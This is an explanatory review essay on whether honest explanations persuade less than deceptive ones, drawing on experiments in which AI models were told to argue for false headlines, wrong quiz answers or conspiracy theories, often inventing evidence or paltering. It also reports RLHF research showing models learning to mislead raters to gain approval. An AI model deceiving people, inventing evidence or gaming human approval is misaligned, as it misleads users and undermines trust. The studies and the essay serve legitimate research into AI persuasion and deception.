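# Why honest explanations may persuade less than deceptive ones

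## What is being compared when an honest explanation is said to persuade less?

Psychologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether someone who must tell the truth argues at a disadvantage. An honest explainer has to admit doubt, mention awkward facts and leave out false reasons, while a dishonest one can choose whether to do so. The question now matters more in practice because many people get explanations from AI systems, and developers train those systems partly on whether people approve of the output.

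A car owner asks two mechanics about a rattle on cold mornings. The first says there is about a 70% chance that it is a loose heat shield, but a worn timing chain can sound much the same, and she wants to hear the engine warm before ruling that out. The second says it is the heat shield, because the factory fitted that year's model with bolts from a bad batch and he has replaced a dozen this month. He made up both the bad batch and the dozen replacements. Both mechanics blame the heat shield, and they may well be right, but the owner could easily find the second more convincing.

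Here, an explanation is the set of reasons someone gives for thinking an answer is right. Persuasion is the change those reasons produce in what the audience believes. Researchers measure it as movement on a belief scale or as the share of people who accept the answer after hearing the reasons. A move towards a false belief counts as much as a move towards a true one.

An honest explainer asserts only what she believes, states her real degree of confidence and does not hide important contrary evidence, but she can still be wrong. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right, so it can't be judged from a single case. The first mechanic is well calibrated if the heat shield turns out to be the cause in about 70% of the rattles for which she gives it a 70% chance.

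An unconstrained explainer can say whatever convinces, true or not, so the category includes more than liars. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose account Prospect magazine summarises, distinguished the liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to misrepresent it, from the bullshitter, who does not care about it and may say true things by accident. Both are unconstrained explainers, and so is someone who tells the truth only because it happens to be convincing.

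### The subset argument

The basic case for a dishonest advantage is short. Fix a question, a conclusion and an audience. Let A be the collection of all explanations anyone could give for that conclusion, and let H be those an honest explainer could give. Everything in H is also in A, since nothing stops an unconstrained explainer from being honest. Write p(e) for the probability that the audience accepts the conclusion after hearing explanation e. Then:

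max of p(e) over A ≥ max of p(e) over H

A mechanic who is free to deceive can also give any honest explanation, so his most convincing option is at least as convincing as that of a colleague who must be honest. Suppose the most convincing honest account of the rattle persuades 60 owners in 100. If some invented story persuades 80, he persuades 20 more owners by telling it. If the best invented story persuades only 50, he gives the honest account and persuades 60, as his colleague does.

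This shows only that deception can be at least as convincing as honesty, which allows for a tie. For deception to persuade more, people must find some invented explanation more convincing than every honest one. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, offers reasons to expect this. True claims are tightly constrained by the world, whereas a misleading argument can start from false premises or take invalid steps, and a persuader can shape it to whatever the audience finds intuitive or comforting. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen reaches a similar view in *The seductions of clarity* by considering how people decide when to stop thinking. People take a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have looked into a matter enough, and a manipulator can build a system of ideas to produce that feeling, much as a restaurant that ignores health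 can cook purely for taste. Both works argue that deception should have an advantage, but neither measures it.

### Where the premises give way

The inequality applies to real persuasion only if the two explainers are equally skilled and argue for the same conclusion, lying carries no penalty, and the audience cannot tell which explainer has to be honest.

Skill matters because the inequality compares the best explanation in each collection, and real explainers seldom find the best. A larger collection doesn't help someone who searches it badly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, paired people online and had one try to talk the other into a randomly assigned answer to a factual or reasoning question. On the final question, persuaders arguing for a false answer succeeded 43% of the time when they had first chosen that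 answer themselves, and 26% when they had first chosen the true one. Persuaders arguing for a true answer succeeded 56% of the time when they had first chosen it, and 74% when they had first got the question wrong. Disbelief went with both the lowest and the highest success rates, so it can hardly be just a handicap, although people may find it hard to make a good case for something they think is false. All four figures come from only 123 conversations.

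Suppose the second mechanic wants to sell a timing chain. He can no longer use the honest mechanic's case for the heat shield, because he is arguing for a different conclusion, so neither mechanic is guaranteed to be at least as persuasive as the other. The honest mechanic may have evidence that the second can't match, such as a shield that visibly moves when pushed. If the second mechanic may choose his conclusion as well as his reasons, and cares only about being believed, he can again be at least as persuasive, because he can give the honest mechanic's entire answer when he has nothing more convincing.

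Lying can also make an explainer less persuasive if the lie is caught. *Verification Required* (2026) describes a game in which a language model sends claims to a receiver who can pay to check some of them. If a perfect check catches a lie, the sender's persuasion score for that round drops to zero. Under a similar rule, suppose an invention would win over 80 owners in 100 if undetected, and they detect it with probability c. Its expected score is 80 × (1 − c), which falls below the honest explanation's 60 once c passes 25%. An explainer who foresees this will tell the truth and do as well as the honest one, while an explainer who lies anyway will do worse. The value of c depends heavily on the subject. As Nguyen points out, bridges built on a bad theory fall down, but moral and aesthetic claims have no such test, and laypeople cannot easily check much of science either.

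The last premise, that the audience does not know who is constrained, matters more than it seems to. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) analyses a game with an urn of two blue balls and one red. A sender sees which ball is drawn and sends a message to a receiver, who earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly. The sender earns $2 whenever the guess is red. If the sender may say anything and cannot bind himself in advance, he will say "red" every time. A receiver who knows this ignores him and guesses blue, the likelier colour, so the sender earns nothing. If the rules instead let the sender tell the truth or conceal it but never misstate it, "red" proves that the ball is red, and he earns $2 one time in three.

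In this game, the smaller set of messages persuaded more often. The subset argument fails here because it assumes that p(e) depends only on the explanation, when it also depends on the sender: the word "red" is conclusive evidence from one sender and no evidence from the other.

Senders in the laboratory largely behaved as the theory predicts. In sessions where they could revise a messaging plan after seeing the ball, the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess an ideal receiver would make was 0.02 for senders free to misreport and 0.99 for senders who could only reveal or conceal. Receivers depart further from the theory. In earlier experiments that Fréchette and colleagues review, people trusted senders too much when those senders could lie, and were not suspicious enough of silence when they could not. Outside the laboratory, audiences often do not know whether the sender can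 lie. Participants in a study by Jones and colleagues could not tell whether an AI adviser's false claims came from instructions to mislead or from honest error, even when feedback had taught them to rely on it less. The premise therefore looks roughly right for ordinary audiences, though it fails for an ideal one.

### Two questions, four cells

An explanation can argue for a true or a false conclusion, and the explainer may or may not be required to be honest, which gives four cases. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, come close to testing all four. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with the AI model GPT-4o and rated it again. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. In one study they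 let it lie, and in another they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Their fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against one nearly always meant arguing for a true conclusion. The table shows the average change in belief in the direction the model argued.

| | Conclusion true | Conclusion false |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest explainer** | A right answer, with its real uncertainty. Nearest test: 11.0 points | An honest mistake. Nearest test: 4.6 points |
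| **Unconstrained explainer** | A right answer, backed by whatever convinces. 12.9 points | A wrong answer, backed by whatever convinces. 11.9 points |

When the model argued for a true conclusion, the accuracy rule reduced its persuasive effect by about two points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The subset argument allows for this kind of near-tie. The reduction was about seven points when the conclusion was false, partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in roughly 15% of conversations. Even when it was allowed to lie, the model made few false claims when the facts supported its conclusion. Only 4.5% of its checkable claims were false when it argued against a theory, compared with 22.8% when it argued for one.

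The top row only approximates honest explanation. A fully honest explainer would not argue for a theory she disbelieved, so the honest-and-false cell should contain only sincere errors. Under the accuracy rule, GPT-4o still argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, and it could select true facts that misled. The rule also did not ask it to state its doubts, so 11.0 points may overstate what a fully honest explainer would achieve.

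Most studies compare only two of the cells, and not always the same two. Jones and colleagues let their persuaders say anything and varied whether the assigned answer was true, which compares the cells in the bottom row. This measures the truth advantage, the extra persuasion gained by arguing for a true conclusion instead of a false one, but not how much persuasion is lost by being honest. Their transcripts do contain examples of the bottom-left cell. Human persuaders assigned a true answer made false statements in 35% of their conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, though it is unclear whether these were inventions or mistakes.

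*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment with news headlines in which deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The deceptive explanations also argued for the wrong verdict on the headline, so the difference combines the effect of dishonesty with the effect of arguing for a different verdict.

For someone choosing between two conflicting answers, the diagonal is still the comparison that matters. At most one answer is right, the person doesn't know which, and the harm comes when they believe a false answer with invented support over a true one with honest support. The subset argument can't show which answer will persuade more, because it applies only within a column, where the conclusions are the same. The stakes there are often lower. For example, an owner who believes the second mechanic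 about the heat shield accepts a bad reason and becomes too certain, but still gets the right repair.

### Approval as a training signal

The same choice between answers arises in the training of AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that this process can conflate: whether an output is correct, how a person rates it, and what rating the reward model predicts. Developers want correct outputs, but establishing correctness usually takes experts working without a time limit, which costs too much at the scale of training. In the paper's reading test, which used passages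 of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), three to five untimed readers had settled the right answer to each question, while the people judging the model's answers had three minutes. Approval therefore stands in for correctness where correctness is hard to check. To gain approval, the model may vary its conclusion as well as its reasons, which is the condition under which the subset ordering returns. An honest answer earns a higher reward only as far as the raters' judgements favour it. Optimising for approval can therefore raise approval without raising correctness, as Wen and colleagues found.

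## Do people find deceptive explanations more convincing in experiments?

The most direct evidence that people find deceptive explanations more convincing comes from an experiment with news headlines. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) is the full account of the experiment, which the same group first released as a preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. In the study, 589 people in the United States each judged 20 headlines, producing 11,780 ratings. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a verdict, such as "This is FALSE", while 300 saw a verdict with reasons. About half the explanations defended the wrong verdict, and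 participants learned this only after the experiment.

GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it a headline and had it complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because", producing one case for the right verdict and one for the wrong one. They generated five of each for 40 headlines and ranked the explanations by how closely they kept to the headline and how little they repeated themselves. After checking the top-ranked ones for truth and logic, they kept 28 headlines, each with one explanation they called honest and one they called deceptive. The two sets did not differ detectably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so length and tone probably can't explain the results.

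Deceptive explanations changed ratings by more than honest ones did, by an extra 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones.

A wrong verdict misled people even without reasons. Among participants who saw no reasons, a wrong verdict left belief in false headlines 0.71 points higher than a right verdict did, and belief in true headlines 1.01 points lower. Reasons for the wrong verdict shifted belief by another 0.25 points on both true and false headlines, while reasons for the right verdict added only 0.15 points on true headlines and 0.07 on false ones. These figures are sums of coefficients from the paper's regression. The paper's text reports larger effects for true headlines, 1.72 points for the wrong verdict and 0.72 for the reasons, but those coefficients measure the difference between the effects on true and false headlines.

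A wrong verdict on a false headline had a smaller effect, by 0.35 points, when the explanation was logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a bus tour with a different name, which would not show that the event existed even if the tour were real. On true headlines, validity made no detectable difference. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better at resisting deceptive explanations, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly easier to mislead with reasons.

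A separate group of 610 people judged trivia statements. Wrong verdicts misled them as well, but adding reasons had no detectable further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and accept a verdict without an argument. At least one trivia item seems to have had its labels reversed. The preprint lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and classes the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are bright orange.

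### How much room each side had

The researchers did not register the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations in advance, so it deserves less confidence than a planned test. The comparison also uses the absolute size of each change, which counts a move away from the AI's verdict as persuasion. A third problem is that people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move towards it.

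The paper's own figures allow a check on the second and third problems. True headlines ended with an average rating of 3.77 after an honest explanation, and the average change was 0.54 points, so they must have started at 3.23 or higher. After a deceptive explanation they ended at 2.36, with an average change of 0.94, so they must have started at 3.30 or lower. If people were assigned explanations at random, the starting average was roughly the same in both cases, between 3.23 and 3.30. The same reasoning puts false headlines between 1.96 and 2.00 before any feedback. These ranges are so narrow that nearly all the change in ratings must have been in the direction of the verdict, so using absolute change distorted the results little.

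The unequal room matters more. The table compares each average change with the largest change the scale allowed.

| | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimated rating before feedback** | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| **Change after an honest explanation** | 0.54 of a possible 1.7 points (31%) | 0.39 of a possible 1.0 (40%) |
| **Change after a deceptive explanation** | 0.94 of a possible 2.3 points (42%) | 0.68 of a possible 3.0 (23%) |

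On false headlines, deceptive explanations had three times as much room to shift belief as honest ones but covered a smaller share of it, so their advantage there may only reflect where people started. On true headlines, they produced a larger shift and also covered a larger share of the available room. Dividing by the available room is a crude correction, since people may avoid the ends of a scale for other reasons, but with it the deceptive advantage remains only for true headlines.

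Some of the honest explanations were poor, which may partly explain the result for true headlines. For the true headline "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland", the honest explanation said only that Biden was in Poland in March. The deceptive one said that he had never visited troops there, and that the troops he had visited were in Germany and might later go to Poland. This is more specific and answers the headline directly. Some of the true headlines also sounded false, such as one about rats eating avocados and attacking staff at a New York restaurant, which made any argument for doubt easier to believe. Danry and colleagues suggest instead that deceptive explanations are more novel and emotional, as false news tends to be, but they did not test this.

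This experiment counted an explanation as "honest" if it supported the right verdict. GPT-3 was not required to say only what it believed or to admit doubt, and one of the honest explanations calls Jens Stoltenberg NATO's deputy secretary-general when he was its secretary-general. Both honest and deceptive explanations opened with an unqualified TRUE or FALSE. Both kinds are therefore closest to the bottom row of the previous section's two-by-two table, for unconstrained explainers, so the experiment can't show how much less persuasive an explainer becomes by being honest.

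In an earlier experiment by the same group, honest and deceptive explanations had effects of about the same size. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest*, asked 128 people to judge 14 headlines before and after reading explanations that GPT-3 had written in much the same way. Honest explanations raised a weighted accuracy score by 31 percentage points on true headlines and 17 on false ones. Deceptive explanations lowered it by 11 points on true headlines and 37 on false ones. Averaged across true and false headlines, both changes were about 24 points. The researchers tested whether each kind of explanation changed accuracy but not whether the changes differed in size, so their statistics do not fully support "just as convincing". Presenting the explanations as the work of a human fact-checker or an AI made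 no detectable difference.

The two experiments also had opposite results for true headlines, with honest explanations having a much larger effect than deceptive ones in 2022 and a much smaller effect in 2025. In 2022, explanations that called a headline true moved people more than explanations that called it false, whether or not they were right, but this pattern did not recur in 2025. With only 14 headlines in one experiment and 28 in the other, a few unusual headlines could produce such a reversal. Both experiments show that a language model can persuade people to accept wrong verdicts, but the results are too inconsistent to show whether it does so more easily than it persuades them to accept right ones.

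### Advisers with money at stake

Unequal room also makes a larger experiment harder to interpret. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone, and others chatted with an adviser, either another participant or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly assigned the adviser to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human advisers earned it when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. A follow-up used another model, DeepSeek v3, and a partly different set of questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

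| Adviser | Without advice | Advised towards the right answer | Advised towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 |

Deceptive AI advice changed quiz takers' accuracy by more points than truthful advice did. Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 when it argued for right ones, while DeepSeek lowered it by 17.5 and raised it by 8.3. But people working alone already got at least 70% of the questions right, so truthful advice had fewer answers to change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have hidden some of its benefit. Claude's truthful advice removed 41% of the errors people made on their own, while its deceptive advice reduced their correct answers by 22%. The figures were 34% and 23% for DeepSeek, and 26% and 11%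 for human advisers. By this measure, right answers were easier to argue for than wrong ones in all three cases.

Some questions favoured the truth by design. One set paired a real answer with an invented one, such as Edvard Munch's *The Scream* and a non-existent painting called *The Ballet of the Swan*. An adviser arguing for *The Scream* could describe a picture that most people have seen, while an adviser arguing against it had no real painting to describe.

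This experiment also belongs in the bottom row of the two-by-two table. Claude's instructions allowed it to lie whichever answer it was defending, so a "truthful" argument was one for the right answer, and its reasons could still be false.

The researchers warned participants that the advice might or might not be helpful, so they knew more about the adviser than Danry's participants did. They also seem to have become more careful with practice. The share who followed Claude towards wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed it towards right answers barely changed. Participants complied less with Claude's later advice, good and bad, after a question on which they stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer although Claude had argued against it (60.5% compared with 72.6%). Sceptical people would have more such experiences to begin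 with, which may explain part of the drop. Compliance with human advisers showed no similar drop. These figures fit the earlier point that a lie can harm the explainer more than it helps once the audience catches it, though in this quiz compliance fell too slowly to cancel the effect of bad advice over ten questions.

### People who have not made up their minds

In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, belief had roughly equal room to rise or fall. The researchers accepted only participants who rated their belief in their chosen conspiracy theory between 25 and 75 out of 100 before the conversation. The average rating in the first study was about 55, so the AI could raise belief about as much as it could lower it. The four studies included 3,996 Americans.

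In Study 1, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Study 2 used standard GPT-4o with the same permission to invent evidence, and produced the near-tie in the bottom row of the earlier table. Study 1 belongs in the same row. Neither the true nor the false conclusion had a clear advantage in average belief in either study.

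Participants rated the misleading AI higher, even though the two versions moved belief by similar amounts. In Study 1 they rated the strength of the AI's arguments at 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted the theory and 3.84 when it argued against it. They also reported learning more from the misleading version (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. They judged the two versions about equally biased. The ratings do not show that people enjoy false arguments as such, because everyone had chosen a theory that they found at least partly credible. An AI that promoted the theory was therefore agreeing with them to some extent, while one that attacked it was telling them they were wrong. But anyone who used these ratings to pick the better explanation would have picked the false one.

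The averages hide a difference in how people changed their minds. In Study 1, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promoting a theory tended to make many people believe it slightly more, while arguing against it led a smaller number to abandon it almost entirely. The same pattern appeared in Study 4. Truth may therefore have an advantage in producing large changes of mind, even when the averages are equal. However, the researchers chose to examine the distribution only after seeing the data.

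The false beliefs were also easy to undo, at least straight away. After rating their belief a second time, participants who had heard the case for a theory read a notice saying that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in Study 1, to 5.8 points below their first rating, and by 15.4 points in Study 2, to 3.2 points below. These were close to ideal conditions for a correction, because it came within minutes, the participants knew they had probably been misled, and the AI had a full transcript. Someone who hears a false explanation in ordinary life may get none of these advantages. In Study 4, people who had heard the case against a theory also went through a correction, but it did not reduce the effect of the first conversation.

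### What a rule against lying costs

All the comparisons so far vary the conclusion but let the explainer say anything. Study 3 repeated Study 2 with 818 new participants under the accuracy rule, which limited what the model could say. The rule reduced the model's effect by about two points (about 15%) when the model argued against a theory, the true side, and by about seven points (more than 60%) when it argued for one, the false side.

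The accuracy rule therefore hurt the false side a lot and the true side only a little. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing the subset argument. Someone defending a true conclusion seems to have enough good material without inventing any.

Costello and colleagues attribute the loss on the false side largely to the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o did not promote the theory. In these, it often argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. But the rule also weakened the model's arguments when it did promote the theory. They had only 64% of the effect that standard GPT-4o had achieved in Study 2. On a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for about four of the seven lost points, and the conversations in which the model did not promote the theory account for the other three. A model that always followed the instruction to promote the theory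 would therefore recover only about three points.

The comparison with Study 2 is limited because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two studies, participants in Study 3 were about eleven years younger on average, and Study 3 was not preregistered. The comparison within Study 3 is stronger because participants were randomly assigned to hear the case for or against the theory, and chance would very rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 4.6 and 11.0 points. Under the rule, only 5.9% of the model's checkable claims for the theories were false, but the model still raised belief in the theories, apparently by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

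### Newer models, and what people would share

Study 4 tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2, which were among the most capable models at the time. All four had their normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. The table compares how far three of them and the versions of GPT-4o moved people's beliefs in the direction the model argued.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Share of false claims when arguing for it |
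|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with the accuracy rule | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The newer models were more persuasive whether they argued for the true conclusion or the false one. Claude was more persuasive when arguing for the false conclusion, Gemini when arguing for the true one, and Grok was about equally persuasive for both. Models that made more false claims were not always more persuasive. Claude made far fewer than Gemini but raised belief in the theories by more. This comparison doesn't show how much an additional false claim adds to persuasion, because the models differ in many other ways and Gemini failed to argue for the theory in about 12% of its conversations. The result does fit the researchers'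 view that people respond to a large number of apparent facts, which they cannot check during the conversation.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, promoted a theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was asked to. In 62.5% it argued against the theory, which meant defending a true conclusion, and in most of the rest it declined. Belief fell by 14.0 points among people who were supposed to hear the case in favour, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. The model had no instruction to be accurate, so its developer's training must have had a similar effect to the accuracy rule.

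The 1,272 participants in Study 4 also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. Hearing the case against the theory, which was the true side, had a much larger effect than hearing the case for it. Among people who heard the case against, the share who would publish a supporting post fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish an opposing one rose by 22.2. Among people who heard the case for, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 points after a conversation with Claude and 8.5 after one with Grok, both on the edge of statistical significance, and did not detectably change after one with Gemini. The true side's advantage was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved the way the AI argued.

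One likely reason is that posting something false can damage a person's reputation, while privately believing it has no immediate consequences, so people may hesitate to share even an explanation they find convincing. Participants only said what they would do, since the researchers had good reason not to have them spread conspiracy theories. If the finding carries over to real posts, belief ratings overstate how far a false explanation would spread beyond the person who first heard it.

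### Persuasive wording without a lie

Explanations can also increase agreement with wrong answers when nobody intends to deceive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. The explanations always supported the model's own prediction, so its wrong answers are closer to honest mistakes than to deception, although the extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

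People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Persuasive explanations produced a smaller, statistically doubtful increase, and extremely persuasive ones produced no reliable increase. None of the explanations made people more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, which would explain why accuracy did not improve.

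Some of deception's apparent effect in the headline experiment may therefore come from giving any reasons at all for a wrong answer. The result also shows that trying harder does not by itself make an explainer more convincing, which is the problem of skill from the previous section. GPT-4o was free to exaggerate in the extremely persuasive style, yet the plain explanation did at least as well.

Confident wording may partly explain why some explainers are more convincing. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more absolute words, such as "completely" and "definitely", in the quiz conversations than the human advisers did. Using a statistical model, they linked these words to about 1.5 points of Claude's lead of nearly eight points in how often people followed its advice. DeepSeek used such words even more often but was less persuasive overall, so absolute wording can't fully explain the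 differences in persuasiveness. Claude also used fewer hedges, such as "maybe" or "probably", but how often an adviser hedged did not predict whether people followed the advice. The researchers counted these words in finished conversations and did not vary them, so we can't tell from their data how people would have responded to the same answer given with more doubt.

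## What does an honest explainer lose by admitting uncertainty?

An honest explainer who admits uncertainty may be less convincing, because people often take certainty as a sign that the speaker knows. The honest mechanic gave a 70% chance that the rattle came from a loose heat shield, while her rival simply said that it did. Even if he hadn't invented a bad batch of bolts and earlier repairs, he might have been more convincing just because he left out the doubt.

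Psychologists call the rule of thumb that more confident speakers know more the confidence heuristic. Thomas and McFadyen proposed it in 1995 for people who want the same outcome but have different information. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, give the example of two friends choosing between two restaurants. One has heard about both from her sister, and the other knows nothing about either. She will probably speak more confidently, and he does well to go along with her even if she never gives her reasons. The rule works as long as speakers are more confident when they have better evidence and have no reason to mislead. A used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for five more years has a reason to mislead, so a sensible buyer discounts his confidence.

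### Confidence that follows knowledge

Pulford and colleagues tested whether the better-informed person in a pair prevails. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a suspect among nine photographs. Each student had a composite picture of the suspect, like those police make from witness descriptions, and could describe it but not show it. On most trials, one student's picture closely resembled one of the photographs and the other's resembled none. Each student earned 40p if the pair chose the right face, 20p if they agreed on a wrong one and nothing if they disagreed.

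Pairs agreed on the right face in 61% of these trials and on a wrong face in 32%. In a pilot study, people who worked alone with the weak picture chose the right face only 7% of the time. Students with strong evidence also reported more confidence (70 out of 100, compared with 57), but they gave these ratings after the conversation, when the partners had already influenced each other.

Two further experiments, with 82 and 78 people, used geometric shapes, which give people less to describe. Each person judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third, and again only one member of each pair had a clear comparison. Pairs agreed on the right shape in 86% and 85% of trials. With only two options, some of this agreement would happen by chance. Both members would have picked the right shape about 48% of the time without talking, based on how often people in the pilot chose correctly on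 their own.

In the third experiment, pairs who talked by instant messenger did about as well as those who talked face to face, so the better-informed person did not need a confident expression or tone of voice. Proposing an answer first seemed to matter more. Members with strong evidence did so in 73% of trials, but among members with weak evidence, going first was also correlated with persuading the partner (0.43). Speaking first is therefore an easy signal of knowledge to fake, since someone who knows nothing can do it too.

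These experiments don't show how much of the persuasion came from confidence itself, because the researchers varied how much each person knew, and the pairs could exchange reasons as well as signs of confidence. To isolate the effect of confidence, researchers would need to vary it while keeping the speaker's knowledge the same.

### Confidence without knowledge

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident, giving 80%, for example, where the first gave 65%. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that the two advisers always leaned the same way and were right about 18 of the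 24 stocks. The overconfident adviser's estimates were therefore closer to the outcome for those 18, and a student judging stock by stock could easily mistake this for greater skill.

Sah and colleagues separated confidence from accuracy more cleanly. Their participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, received advice from a fictional adviser, and revised their guesses. The adviser named a ten-pound range and gave a confidence level that averaged 95% for some participants and 30% for others. At either level, the adviser was right about five photographs in a row or wrong about all five, so confidence did not indicate accuracy. The researchers measured influence as how far participants moved from their first guess toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. A score of 1 meant that they adopted the advice completely.

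In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of these five photographs. Advisers who were wrong received an average credibility rating of 2.23 if they had been confident and 2.84 if they had been modest. Advisers who were right received 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if modest. Overconfidence therefore damaged an adviser's reputation when people could see the errors, but it had no detectable effect on influence. Influence depended on accuracy (0.84 for right advisers and 0.54 for wrong ones).

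The second study, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could find out whether the adviser was right. Some learned this for free after each photograph, and some never learned it. Others could buy the information for one lottery ticket and could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows the advisers' average influence.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Modest adviser |
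|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When feedback was free, the difference in persuasiveness between confident and modest advisers was small enough to be due to chance. The difference was larger when feedback cost a ticket and largest when there was no feedback. Without feedback, advisers who were wrong were as persuasive as those who were right.

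When people had to pay for feedback, they also checked confident advisers less often, buying feedback on about 13% of occasions, compared with 32% when the adviser was modest. Confidence thus made advice more persuasive and people less likely to discover that it was wrong. Confident advisers had about twice the influence of modest ones among participants who never paid (0.83 against 0.42), but confidence made no difference to an adviser's influence among those who paid at least once. However, people who choose to check may be more careful to begin with.

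It was reasonable to follow the confident adviser, because someone who is 95% sure normally deserves more weight than someone who is 30% sure. Participants could not have known that the researchers had made confidence unrelated to accuracy. The gap in confidence between the two advisers was also much wider than the gap between 70% and certainty, so the honest mechanic would probably lose less influence than the modest advisers did.

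Competition can increase the pressure to overstate. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. According to the blog post *do we prefer confidence or expertise* (2011), buyers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four advisers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when each buyer could only take or leave the advice of a single adviser.

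Radzevick and Moore report that overconfidence helped advisers sell both with and without competition, but that competition made advisers more overconfident, even when they differed in quality. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong. But if buyers first choose by stated confidence, an honest adviser who admits uncertainty may never get the chance to show that her advice is good.

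### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

People may dislike an adviser who seems unsure without disliking advice that includes uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested the two separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about uncertain events such as baseball games. In examples from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), some advisers said flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win, while others began with "I am not sure, but I think". Gaertig and Simmons separately varied whether the advice itself was certain. Uncertain advice might give the Cubs a 57% chance, call them "more likely" to win, or predict a range of scores.

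Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but they rated advice that contained a probability or a range at least as highly as advice that sounded certain. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. The one exception was that participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably", a very common hedge.

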